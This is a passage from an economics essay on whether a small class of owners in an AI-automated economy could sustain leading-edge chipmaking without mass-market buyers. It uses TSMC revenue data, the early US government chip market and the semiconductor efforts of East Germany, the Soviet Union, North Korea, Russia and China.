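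The result depends on the $20,000 margin. Buyers accept it because they expect an accelerator to earn more than it costs and because few companies make anything comparable. Stronger competition or a fall in what AI labour can earn would cut the margin. Owners who designed chips for their own data centres wouldn't need a margin, but would have to pay the fixed cost directly.

### From phones to data centres

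TSMC breaks down its revenue by the type of product its chips go into. In 2019, smartphones brought in 49% and high-performance computing (HPC) 30%, according to its *Q4 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2020). HPC has since overtaken smartphones, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) and its two most recent earnings calls. The journalist 张 published a transcript of the latest call, from October 2026, in *台积电法说会*.

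| Period | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 35% | 53% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 32% | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22% | 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 68% |

TSMC sells more to phone companies than it used to, even though phones make up a smaller share of its revenue. Phone revenue rose from about $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2019 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $3 billion to almost $32 billion.

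In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's total operating costs were about $19.3 billion, including depreciation of its existing plants. Even if every other customer had disappeared and TSMC had saved nothing on materials or staff, HPC revenue would have covered these costs with $12.4 billion to spare. At the end of 2019, it would have covered less than half of TSMC's costs. An owner class that took over now would therefore inherit a chip industry that data centres could probably sustain, whereas the industry of 2019 was built around phones.

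HPC also includes products outside data centres. TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* lists PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations in the category alongside servers, and TSMC doesn't report revenue for each separately. But HPC revenue could have been 39% lower that quarter and still have covered the costs. Household devices are unlikely to account for that much of it after several years of growth driven mainly by AI.

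The $19.3 billion does not include new plants, on which TSMC spent $13.8 billion in the same quarter. Its budget for this spending in 2026 is $60 to 64 billion, compared with $14.9 billion in 2019. 张 reports that analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If data-centre orders merely stopped rising, TSMC could cancel much of this spending, and toolmakers such as ASML would be the first to lose sales.

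For now, though, the toolmakers face more demand than they can meet. ASML (2026) said in July that it expected sales of €43 to 45 billion for the year, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Two such increases would raise output by 69%, whereas output in Binder's round-the-clock economy, which doubles in less than a year, would more than quadruple over the same period. This supports his reader's suspicion that chips would delay the transition.

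### Outbidding the phone buyer

The memory shortage of 2026 was a mild example of ordinary consumers competing with data centres for chips. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory. Memory makers moved capacity to the more profitable product, and the price of ordinary memory rose sharply. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year.

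TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July and again in October that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. TSMC's revenue from consumer electronics other than phones and computers fell by 12% in the third quarter. The chip industry as a whole still did extremely well, and one memory company had a gross margin of 86%.

This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that chipmakers need a large number of buyers. When a few companies offered more money than a great many households, manufacturers served the companies and earned record profits. (It is weaker evidence about a world without phone buyers, because there were still more than a billion of them, and their purchases went on paying for part of the plant.)

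### Where the data centres' money comes from

A handful of companies place most of the orders. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on plant and equipment. Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to spend $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Using the middle of each range, the three companies' planned spending adds up to about $500 billion, or eight times TSMC's record budget. Some of that money pays for buildings and power supplies, and in Amazon's case for warehouses.

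TSMC asks these companies what they will need, but it doesn't simply add up their answers. Wei believes each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive expects to win. TSMC therefore sends its own staff to American data centres to check on the buildings, server racks and power supplies. These checks make it unlikely that chips will sit in a warehouse, but they can't establish that anybody will pay enough for what the chips do.

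Much of the money that covers the chip industry's fixed costs now comes indirectly from ordinary people. Nearly all of Meta's revenue and roughly three quarters of Alphabet's come from advertising, which other companies buy mainly to reach shoppers. Amazon earns money from the same shoppers directly. If most households had nothing to spend, companies would have little reason to advertise to them, and Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would lose the income that now pays for their data centres.

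Investors also expect AI to bring in much more revenue than it does now. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported annual revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, a small fraction of $500 billion. To justify the spending, AI companies need to sell far more to the billion or so people who use AI and to their employers. Some chip companies are also financing their own customers. When a chip company lends a customer the money to buy chips, the sale depends even more on the revenue that customer later earns from others. An analyst on TSMC's July call asked whether it would do the same, and Wei said it had no such arrangement.

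The boom is good evidence that a few large buyers can pay the fixed costs of leading-edge chips if they have the money and want enough computing power. But their money comes from nearly everyone, so the boom isn't an example of an economy without a mass market.

In the hard case, whether companies would still want AI chips depends on the work the chips do. A phone company that lost its subscribers would have no use for an AI system to answer their calls, while a mining company would still need one as long as owners kept ordering machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, electronics makes up 6.4% of output. If the 10,000 owners spent that share of their $10 trillion on electronics, they would buy $640 billion worth a year. That is well over three times TSMC's sales in 2026, although the $640 billion covers more than chips. If the owners mostly wanted land and handmade furniture, they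 might not buy enough electronics to keep one fab busy.

### One buyer in the 1960s

At first, the chip industry had close to a single customer, the US government. The figures come from John Tilton's 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*, which counts NASA and several civilian agencies as well as the armed forces in the government's share.

| Year | US production of integrated circuits | Average price | Government share |
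|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

The most important early uses of chips were in the Minuteman II missile and the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Their designers needed light, reliable electronics and, unlike most commercial buyers, would pay $50 for a chip that did very little by modern standards. As production grew, prices fell, and makers of computers and other civilian equipment began to buy chips.

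The government's share fell because other buyers' purchases grew faster than its own, which rose from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968. The figures also allow an estimate of how much the government gained from those other buyers. Annual output grew from 80,000 chips to about 134 million over the same period, and the average price fell by roughly 25% each time output doubled. At the 1968 price, $115 million would have bought about 49 million chips. If only those chips had been produced, the same relationship implies a price of about $3.50 instead of $2.33. This estimate is rough, since military chips cost more than average and prices also fell for other reasons, but it suggests that a single determined buyer could have achieved most of the early reduction in cost.

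In the 1960s, companies could set up a chip production line for a few million dollars, so a missile programme was a big enough customer to get several companies started. A modern fab costs thousands of times as much.

### The Pentagon's search for a secure supplier

As the civilian chip market grew, the US military became a minor customer, with about 1% of the market by most estimates. It still wanted some advanced chips from a source that no foreign government could tamper with or cut off. Around 1990 the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, opened its own chip plant at Fort Meade in Maryland. Commercial plants soon had more advanced processes, and the agency couldn't justify the cost of keeping up.

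In 2004 IBM agreed to make chips for the Pentagon and the National Security Agency in its American fabs under special security. But those fabs were losing money, and in 2015 IBM paid another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, $1.5 billion to take them over. GlobalFoundries belonged to the government of Abu Dhabi, so the Pentagon had to work out how to keep its supply secure. Then in 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its work on 7-nanometre chips because it didn't expect enough customers to pay for them. The Pentagon still had a trusted source of older chips, but it had none for leading-edge chips. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to provide a secure supply of newer chips.

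The Pentagon could have paid for its own leading-edge fab, but it didn't need enough chips to justify one. If a $25 billion plant lasted five years and its process needed $14 billion of research a year, the annual cost would be about 2% of the American military budget. A radar or missile may use a few thousand chips of one design, often an old design, because the military keeps its equipment for decades. An exclusive fab would have been almost idle, and buying a small share of another fab's output was far cheaper.

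The 10,000 owners would resemble the Pentagon if they wanted advanced chips only for their aircraft and medical scanners, but they would need far more to run their robots and data centres. The Pentagon had to accept decisions by IBM and GlobalFoundries that suited the other 99% of the market. The owners, by contrast, would be the whole market, so no supplier could stay in business by ignoring them, but no other buyers would share the cost.

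### What it would cost each owner

It is possible to estimate roughly what the whole leading edge spends each year on research and new plant:

| Companies | Research and new plant per year |
|---|---|
| TSMC (2026) | $76 billion |
| Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel | about $170 billion |
| ASML (2025) | $7.5 billion |
| Other large toolmakers | about $15 billion |
| Total | about $270 billion |

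The figures for TSMC and ASML come from their own reports, with all of TSMC's operating expenses counted as research. The other two figures are rounded estimates based on recent spending or plans at the companies they cover, and could easily be off by 25%.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $270 billion is a little over 0.2% of it. Divided among 10,000 owners, it is $27 million each, or 2.7% of an income of $1 billion. The share is higher because the owners' combined income in this example is only a twelfth of present world output. This is a substantial expense, more than twice the 1.25% they would pay for 50 new drugs a year, but they could clearly afford it.

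The bill could be smaller for several reasons. The industry is expanding rapidly, and owners who only wanted to replace worn-out plant would spend much less. Keeping one memory maker instead of three and doing without TSMC's rivals might halve the total. The table also counts some money twice, because a chipmaker's spending on new plant includes the price of ASML's machines, and that price already covers ASML's research. AI labour would also reduce salary costs.

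But the total leaves out research by chip designers such as Nvidia and Apple, who spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it, and the electricity, chemicals and blank wafers that fabs have to buy. It also leaves out the older kinds of chips that control power supplies, read sensors and run motors, which every robot and server needs. Processes older than 7 nanometres still account for 21% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and the company is adding some older capacity in Japan and Germany. Other companies make most of the world's older chips, in hundreds of fabs that also supply chips for cars and washing machines.

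The suppliers are the largest omission. ASML has 5,100 of them, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The price ASML pays for a part already covers some of the supplier's fixed costs, but often only a small share, because the supplier has other customers. For example, a company might sell 2% of its special glass to ASML and the rest to makers of cameras and televisions. If those makers closed, ASML would have to cover 50 times as much of the glass company's fixed costs or lose the glass.

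Nobody has added up what it would cost to support the suppliers. If each of the 5,100 had fixed costs of $100 million a year and no customers left outside the chip industry, the total would be $510 billion a year, or $51 million per owner. That is nearly twice as much as all the research and new plant in the table, and it doesn't include the fixed costs of the suppliers' own suppliers.

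## What economies cut off from world markets managed to make

East Germany, the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China have all tried to keep an advanced industry going with few customers or without normal access to foreign suppliers. Their populations, budgets and results were very different.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany, with between 16 and 17 million people, earned Western currency partly by exporting machine tools, which by the 1970s needed chips. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics, as Marotz recounts in *GDR 1-megabit memory chip* (2021). The party declared chips a key technology. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police files, the state spent billions of marks on them over the next twelve years.

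Historians often put the investment at about 14 billion marks, with a similar sum for research and several billion more in hard currency for Western equipment. These figures are rough, but investment and research together come to about a tenth of one year's national income.

East Germany's semiconductor production rose by almost 800% in eight years, according to *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three books. But production in the rest of the world grew faster, and East Germany's share of the world market halved during the 1980s to 0.4%. The country remained four or five years behind West Germany and seven or eight behind the United States.

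In 1988 the government presented the U61000, a memory chip that held one megabit, or about 35 typewritten pages. Western companies had been mass-producing the equivalent for two years. The research centre in Dresden made only small quantities, and each chip would have cost about 100 times as much as a Western one. (The East German mark had no market exchange rate, so the ratio is approximate.)

Gerhard Schürer, who ran the State Planning Commission, had already suggested putting more of the money into mechanical engineering. The party's economic leadership replied that microelectronics was a strategic task of the first rank, in a response published by the history website Chronik der Mauer. In October 1989 Schürer told the party that East German chips cost several times the world level and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year.

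Inexperience must explain only part of that hundredfold cost. Irwin and Klenow found that the cost of making memory chips falls 20% with each doubling of past output. At that rate, a company with a thousandth of its rivals' experience would pay about nine times as much per chip. For inexperience alone to raise the cost 100 times, the company's past output would have to be 1.6 million times smaller than its rivals'. The rest of the extra cost probably came from a combination of a nearly idle plant and the difficulty of equipping it.

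Western governments banned the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc, so the secret police obtained machines, software and know-how in the West, and engineers copied imported chips. This partly worked, but it made the industry secretive. At Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics company that led much of the programme, officials had smuggled equipment and military work to hide. Buthmann writes in *Kadersicherung* that the party had promised military inventions would spread to civilian production, but that secrecy spread at Zeiss instead.

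### The Soviet copy of an IBM computer

The Soviet Union had about 240 million people in 1970, and the five East European countries that joined its computer programme had another 80 million or so. Nearly all the programme's customers were ministries, state enterprises and the armed forces.

Soviet engineers could design good computers. Their BESM-6 came close to the best Western machines, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, but Soviet factories built only a few hundred. The government wanted a family of compatible machines that it could produce in the tens of thousands. IBM had introduced such a family, the System/360, in 1964. In a 1966 study, a Moscow institute listed the IBM series among the examples worth considering, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. By 1969, according to a CIA report, the Soviet Union and its partners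 had settled on IBM's pattern for their new family, which they called Ryad ("series").

Copying the System/360 offered large savings. IBM had spent about $5 billion developing it and preparing to produce it, and IBM's customers had written a great deal of software that would run on a faithful copy. The Soviet programme also had too few people who could write its own software. The museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, an insider's account, describes how the institute's experienced staff did not cover the full range of work, so it hired many recent graduates to fill the gaps. The essay gives this as a decisive reason for adopting IBM's software.

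The plan called for 35,000 Ryad machines across the bloc by 1980, but factories made somewhat more than 15,000 before the programme ended in 1998. In the 1970s, the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* judged that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. Later that decade, Time magazine reported that the most advanced computers in general Soviet use were close copies of IBM's 1964 line, a design more than ten years old. In 1975, the airline Aeroflot bought two American computers for about $5 million each to automate its international bookings.

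Soviet prices make the total cost of the programme to copy IBM's computers hard to interpret. Copying saved design work, but it guaranteed that Soviet machines would lag behind IBM's. Soviet plants also had to learn to make the parts, since copying a design didn't give them IBM's factories.

### North Korea's missiles

Of the five cases, North Korea most resembles an economy that serves a small elite. Its nuclear and missile industries have essentially one customer, a leadership that can order what it wants regardless of what the population can afford. The country has about 26 million people and a national income of roughly $30 billion, by South Korean estimates. The 10,000 owners in the running example have more than 300 times as much.

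The campaign group ICAN estimated that North Korea spent about $600 million on nuclear weapons in 2022, or 2% of its national income. The country first tested a nuclear device in 2006, 61 years after the United States, and has tested five more since. It has about 50 warheads by outside estimates and has flown missiles with enough range to reach the United States. A very poor economy can therefore produce some formidable technology for a single determined buyer if the technology is old.

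The missiles also contain much newer technology from abroad. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of one that Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024 and found more than 290 foreign electronic components, many less than three years old (*North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components*, 2024). Companies based in the United States had sold 75% of them, European companies 16% and Asian companies 9%, according to Babel's *The North Korean missile launched by Russia over Ukraine contained parts*. Investigators later found a missile from 2024 with parts from 2023 and 2024, according to Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine*, so the parts cannot have been stored for long.

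RNZ (2024) quoted Andriy Kulchytskyi, who leads a Ukrainian military research laboratory, as saying of the missile's electronics that "there is nothing Korean in it". Only the metal was Korean. Militarnyi's *Significant share of Western components was found in DPRK ballistic missiles* reports that even some of the bearings were foreign, of a type common in Japanese cars. The parts North Korea got from abroad are therefore much the same as those NASA's engineers expected to bring in for their lunar factory.

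The 290 components included about 50 different models, so the missile used roughly six of each on average. If North Korea built 100 such missiles a year, it would need about 600 of each model. If developing each model and setting up a line to make it cost $10 million, the total would be $500 million, most of a year's nuclear budget. The parts now cost a few dollars each because factories make them by the million for cars and household appliances sold in other countries, and North Korea has no mass market of its own.

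### Russia after 2022

Russia has about 145 million people, but its chip plants serve a tiny market. Before the invasion of Ukraine, it imported about $1 billion worth of chips a year, according to IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production*. That was about 0.2% of world sales. Russians bought many more chips inside phones and computers assembled abroad, but those purchases helped pay for plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

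Mikron, Russia's leading chipmaker, licensed a 90-nanometre process from the European company STMicroelectronics in 2010. According to ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015), very small production volume and scarce funding hindered the transfer. Leading companies introduced 90-nanometre chips around 2003, and Russian plants have not produced anything more advanced in volume, so Russia is more than 20 years behind.

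Since 2022 the Russian government has also had to worry about chipmaking tools. Russian companies could make only 12% of the 400 or so tools that the country's chip plants use, according to Evertiq's *Russia to spend $2.5 billion on domestic chipmaking tool tech*. The government's $2.5 billion plan pays for 110 research projects and is meant to replace 70% of foreign tools and materials by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry*. The whole budget is about half of what ASML spends on research in a year.

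The first result is a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, which a company in Zelenograd, near Moscow, built with a partner in Belarus. heise online's *Chip production* compares it to 1990s technology. According to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026), the machine was on sale by April 2026, and the company plans to start making a 130-nanometre version in 2027. Shilov's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* reports that the government's timetable had called for domestic production of 90-nanometre chips by the end of 2025 and 28-nanometre chips by 2027.

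After several years of sanctions, Russia still builds its weapons with foreign electronics, despite its long tradition of physics and engineering. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) describes foreign components in the debris of Russian missiles. Russia imports 70 to 90% of its chips from China, and about half of the chips it makes itself are defective, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*. The Insider reported that five older ASML machines were running in Russia in 2022, though ASML says it never sold the country substantial amounts of equipment.

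### China under export controls

China has 1.4 billion people, and its chip industry had sales of 1,733 billion yuan (about $240 billion) in 2025, or 27.4% of the world market according to 中财网's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026). The country made 484 billion chips that year, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The government's main chip investment fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014, and local governments have added more.

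The United States cut Huawei off from American equipment in 2019 and extended the controls to the whole Chinese chip industry in 2022. China has never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. To make fine patterns with these machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, which adds steps and lowers the yield.

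Even so, SMIC made the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025. It performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to an analysis cited in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026).

China is much further behind in lithography machines. In July 2026 it began producing its own immersion machines, roughly 20 years after ASML introduced the technology, and expected to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and remain far from matching ASML's, a source told Reuters (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, The Straits Times, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China has also built a prototype EUV machine, but it is years from production.

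A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still turn out right, because five untested machines are not commercial-scale production. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, nevertheless treats the July news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

China's progress in the rest of the chip supply chain is mixed. Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed in the country's fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) puts their share by value at only about 23%, which suggests that foreign companies still supply the more expensive tools. DIGITIMES reports in *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE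 claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a lithography company, says more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines are Chinese. Yet Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs, according to James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

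China once aimed to make 70% of its chips at home by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. In *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, Li (2026) reports a forecast that the country will make 66% of its advanced chips at home in 2035. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes breakthroughs along the whole chip supply chain a top priority, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

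SMIC is not held back by a shortage of customers. In the third quarter of 2026 it ran at 97.3% of capacity and took in $3.19 billion, 34% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Depreciation, a fixed cost, made up about 42% of its cost of sales, and with the plant full, the cost of sales fell slightly even as revenue rose by $184 million from the previous quarter. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that customers in China provided 90.8% of the revenue.

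But most of the demand in that home market ultimately comes from ordinary people. Phones, computers, tablets, wearables and other consumer electronics brought in about 81% of SMIC's wafer revenue, and industry and cars brought in the rest. Companies buy some of those computers, and demand from AI is growing, but SMIC still depends on household products far more than TSMC does. China's progress is therefore weak evidence of what an owner class could do without a mass market.

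### Separating the causes

The ratings in this table are judgements, since every country had several problems at once and nobody can remove one to see what happens.

| Case | Few buyers | Too few skilled people | Central planning | No access to foreign tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, chips | Large | Some | Large | Large |
| Soviet Union, computers | Some | Some | Large | Some |
| North Korea, electronics | Large | Large | Some | Some |
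| Russia, chips | Large | Large | Small | Large |
| China, advanced chips | Small | Small | Small | Large |
| Would AI labour relieve it? | Partly | Mostly | A little | Yes, but slowly |

The clearest case of an industry failing for lack of buyers is East German aircraft manufacturing. The industry was built up in the 1950s, employed 25,000 people and depended on sales to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then converted some of its own military aircraft plants to civilian production and did not want a competitor. East Germany shut the whole industry in 1961, writing off billions of marks. Officials blamed a prototype's disastrous first flight, but according to the review of the three books, the loss of the one big customer is a more likely cause. Firm Soviet orders would have prevented the closure.

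Taiwan had about 20 million people when TSMC started there in 1987, using technology from the Dutch company Philips. The small population did not handicap TSMC, which could sell to the whole world and buy the best machines. East German chipmakers had neither advantage, so comparing the two cases can't show how much each advantage mattered.

In a small market, AI labour would help mainly by saving salaries, and the Soviet Ryad computers are a rough guide to how much those savings would help. Soviet engineers copied much of IBM's design for far less than IBM had paid to develop it, and AI might make design similarly cheap. The Soviet factories still fell years behind schedule.

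Russian manufacturers also bought too few chips to keep a modern plant busy, but owners running millions of robots would need enough chips to keep one busy.

**A shortage of skilled people** is the cause that AI labour would relieve most directly. The Soviet programme could have used AI programmers, and Russia could have used AI to replace the scientists who emigrated. AI would help less with unwritten know-how.

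A lack of skills probably held East German chipmaking back less than its results suggest. During the 1990s Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD built plants in Dresden, staffed by many engineers from the old East German industry, and the area became one of Europe's main centres of chip production. With Western machines, generous subsidies and access to world markets, the same local workforce could make competitive chips.

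**Central planning.** The figures for East Germany's lag imply that West Germany was about three years behind the United States, even though it had a market economy and faced no embargo. Planning, the embargo and the small market can therefore explain only the further four or five years by which East Germany trailed West Germany.

Olaf Klenke argues in his book that historians blame planning too much for the Soviet bloc falling behind, since the bloc grew fast under the same system in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks it fell behind later because Western companies spread their research and production over many countries, and the bloc couldn't. He quotes the economist Alec Nove, who thought the one great advantage of planning was that leaders could concentrate resources on their priorities without worrying about profit. That would help an owner class that wanted something unprofitable. But it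 suits a missile programme better than an industry with thousands of specialised suppliers, because the planners have to know in advance which parts will run short.

AI might help with that calculation, but it would do less about bad incentives. In *Du und deine Elite!*, Salheiser (2003) examined the careers of 4,451 senior managers in East German electronics, who needed political loyalty as well as qualifications. The historian Joachim Radkau argued that the Soviet Union's willingness to buy outdated machines did the worst damage to East German industry. Manufacturers with a guaranteed customer had little reason to improve. Owners who bought everything from one supplier could have the same problem even if AI systems did all the work, but nothing in the hard case prevents them from having competing suppliers.

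China provides the best evidence that lack of access to foreign tools matters by itself, because it has customers, money and engineers and still cannot make the most advanced chips. But foreign tools are partly the product of foreign skill. An EUV lithography machine took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop, and a country that can't buy one has to redo much of that work. AI labour could speed up the design work more than the testing of prototypes.

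For an owner class that controlled the world's industry, no tools would be foreign unless it split into rival groups.

### Why none of these is a clean test

A clean test would need an economy with very few buyers, abundant skilled labour of the kind AI might provide, and no outside world to learn from, and none of the five comes close. All five had to ration engineers and skilled workers among competing projects, so their failures may exaggerate the difficulty a fully automated economy would face.

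The successes of cut-off economies overstate what a worldwide owner economy could make, because it would have nobody to copy from once it wanted something new. East Germany copied Western chips, the Soviet Union copied IBM computers, and North Korea fitted its missiles with recent American parts. Russia buys from China, and China still buys so many of ASML's older machines that it provided about 16% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026. In each case, customers elsewhere had already paid to develop the product, and mass production had usually made it cheap. Even without smuggling, these countries would have known that the product was possible and roughly how it worked.

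Nobody can calculate how far these opposite errors cancel out. Russia has the smallest chip market and the longest lag, East Germany comes next, and China has by far the largest market and the shortest lag. But China also has the most engineers and spent the most money, so the pattern would look much the same if the number of buyers made no difference.

The lag also matters less than it seems to, because each country was chasing companies that sold to the whole world and could improve every year while still falling further behind. East Germany's semiconductor output grew by roughly 30% a year even as its share of the world market shrank. If the owner class were the entire market, there would be no richer rival to compare it with. Its chips might improve more slowly than today's, or not at all, but the factories could keep running.

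The five governments were also trying to build or catch up with an industry, whereas the owners would take over one that already works.

A small elite may want only a few kinds of advanced product. North Korea's leaders, for example, have paid for warheads and long-range missiles for decades, including during a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. They have not built an industry that makes airliners or develops new drugs, and when they want a foreign car or doctor, they can usually get one.

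## Whether owners would choose to keep advanced industry

The 10,000 owners in the running example would have far more to spend than North Korea's leaders. They could fund the chip industry's research, its new factories and equipment, and 50 new drugs a year with only about 4% of their income, but they could also choose to spend that money on palaces instead.

### The chips owners need in any case

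Even owners who want only a comfortable estate would need AI labour, which runs on chips that wear out. Suppose each owner has 1,000 robots to build, cook, farm and stand guard. On Binder's central assumption, a server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots at once, so the owners' 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. If a chip lasts five years, the owners must replace about 530,000 a year. The $25 billion fab in the earlier example could make 7 million a year, so it would run at about 8% of capacity and cost 0.05% of the owners' income. Keeping its suppliers in business would cost much more, perhaps 5% of income on the rough figures for ASML's suppliers.

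Owners couldn't close this industry and reopen it whenever they liked. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder puts depreciation of the equipment in electronics factories at over 15% a year. At that rate, the equipment loses half its value in little more than four years. Part of that measured loss is obsolescence, though, which wouldn't matter if nobody was making better equipment.

So even unambitious owners have good reason to maintain a chip industry. They have much less reason to improve it, since last decade's robots would keep an estate just as comfortable. They would pay for progress only if they wanted something that existing industry couldn't give them.

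### Longer life, status and space

Longer life is the most convincing candidate, because money can't buy it today. If the owners spent a tenth of their income on ageing research, that would be $1 trillion a year, roughly 20 times the budget of America's National Institutes of Health. Success might also make them more patient investors, since someone who expects to live for 300 years can more easily wait ten years for a project to finish.

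Status is a less reliable motive. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that people care less about how much they have than about how they compare with others. This desire never runs out, so an owner who has enough of everything might still want a bigger spacecraft than her neighbour's, but she might equally want a better portrait, which doesn't require advanced industry. Thompson thinks goods that any robot can make won't impress a lover, and that people will prize the quirks of human work instead.

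Expansion into space could use any amount of machinery. A Forethought podcast on racing to industrialise the solar system lists advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes. It is less obvious what an owner would do with the results. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. One possible reason to claim it is to keep others from doing so.

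### Why restraint might not last

Binder argues that rivalry would keep owners building. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go up in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave up the technology, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring robots and AI. Binder writes that "someone would say yes," since the temptation would never fade.

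Ignoring the temptation is dangerous because faster growth can bring greater military power. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and an automated arsenal needs few soldiers. Binder also compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

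An arms race would reward better chips, engines and materials, giving owners a reason to do research as well as to build. It would not reward most other advanced products. If growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, at Binder's rate of 0.59, a country that spent 1.25% of its output on new drugs would have an economy about 7% smaller after ten years than a rival that spent nothing. A country could probably tolerate that gap, but an owner who was losing the race might be unwilling to.

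It also does not follow that a race would happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### One owner, a thousand or a million

The strength of Binder's argument depends on the number of owners. Suppose their combined income starts at $10 trillion however many there are, and they agree to keep industry at its present size, but one of them secretly reinvests everything and grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 per year. With *N* equal owners, she matches all the others combined after ln(*N* − 1) ÷ 0.59 years.

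| Number of owners | Income each | Cost of a $25 billion fab to one owner | Years for one owner to match the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 trillion | 0.25% of a year's income | No rivals |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 2.5 years' income | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | 2,500 years' income | 23 |

A sole owner has no rivals, so the argument doesn't apply to her. Advanced industry would last as long as she stayed interested in it. She might keep all of it running because she feared death or was curious, but if she decided jet engines weren't worth the trouble, nobody else could pay for them.

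An agreement among a thousand owners to limit growth looks much more fragile. Each is rich enough to build a fab, and one who broke the agreement would be twice as strong as any other owner within 14 months. The others would have to stop her or start growing too.

The other owners might well be able to stop her. Binder's calculation assumes that an economy of any size can make everything it needs, but one owner among a thousand would depend on the others for chips and machines. If the owner of ASML refused to sell to her, she would have to develop lithography machines herself. Export controls on China work this way, and they have held back its progress on the most advanced chips for years without stopping its industry. So the "someone" who says yes has to own one of the few companies everybody depends on, or persuade its owner.

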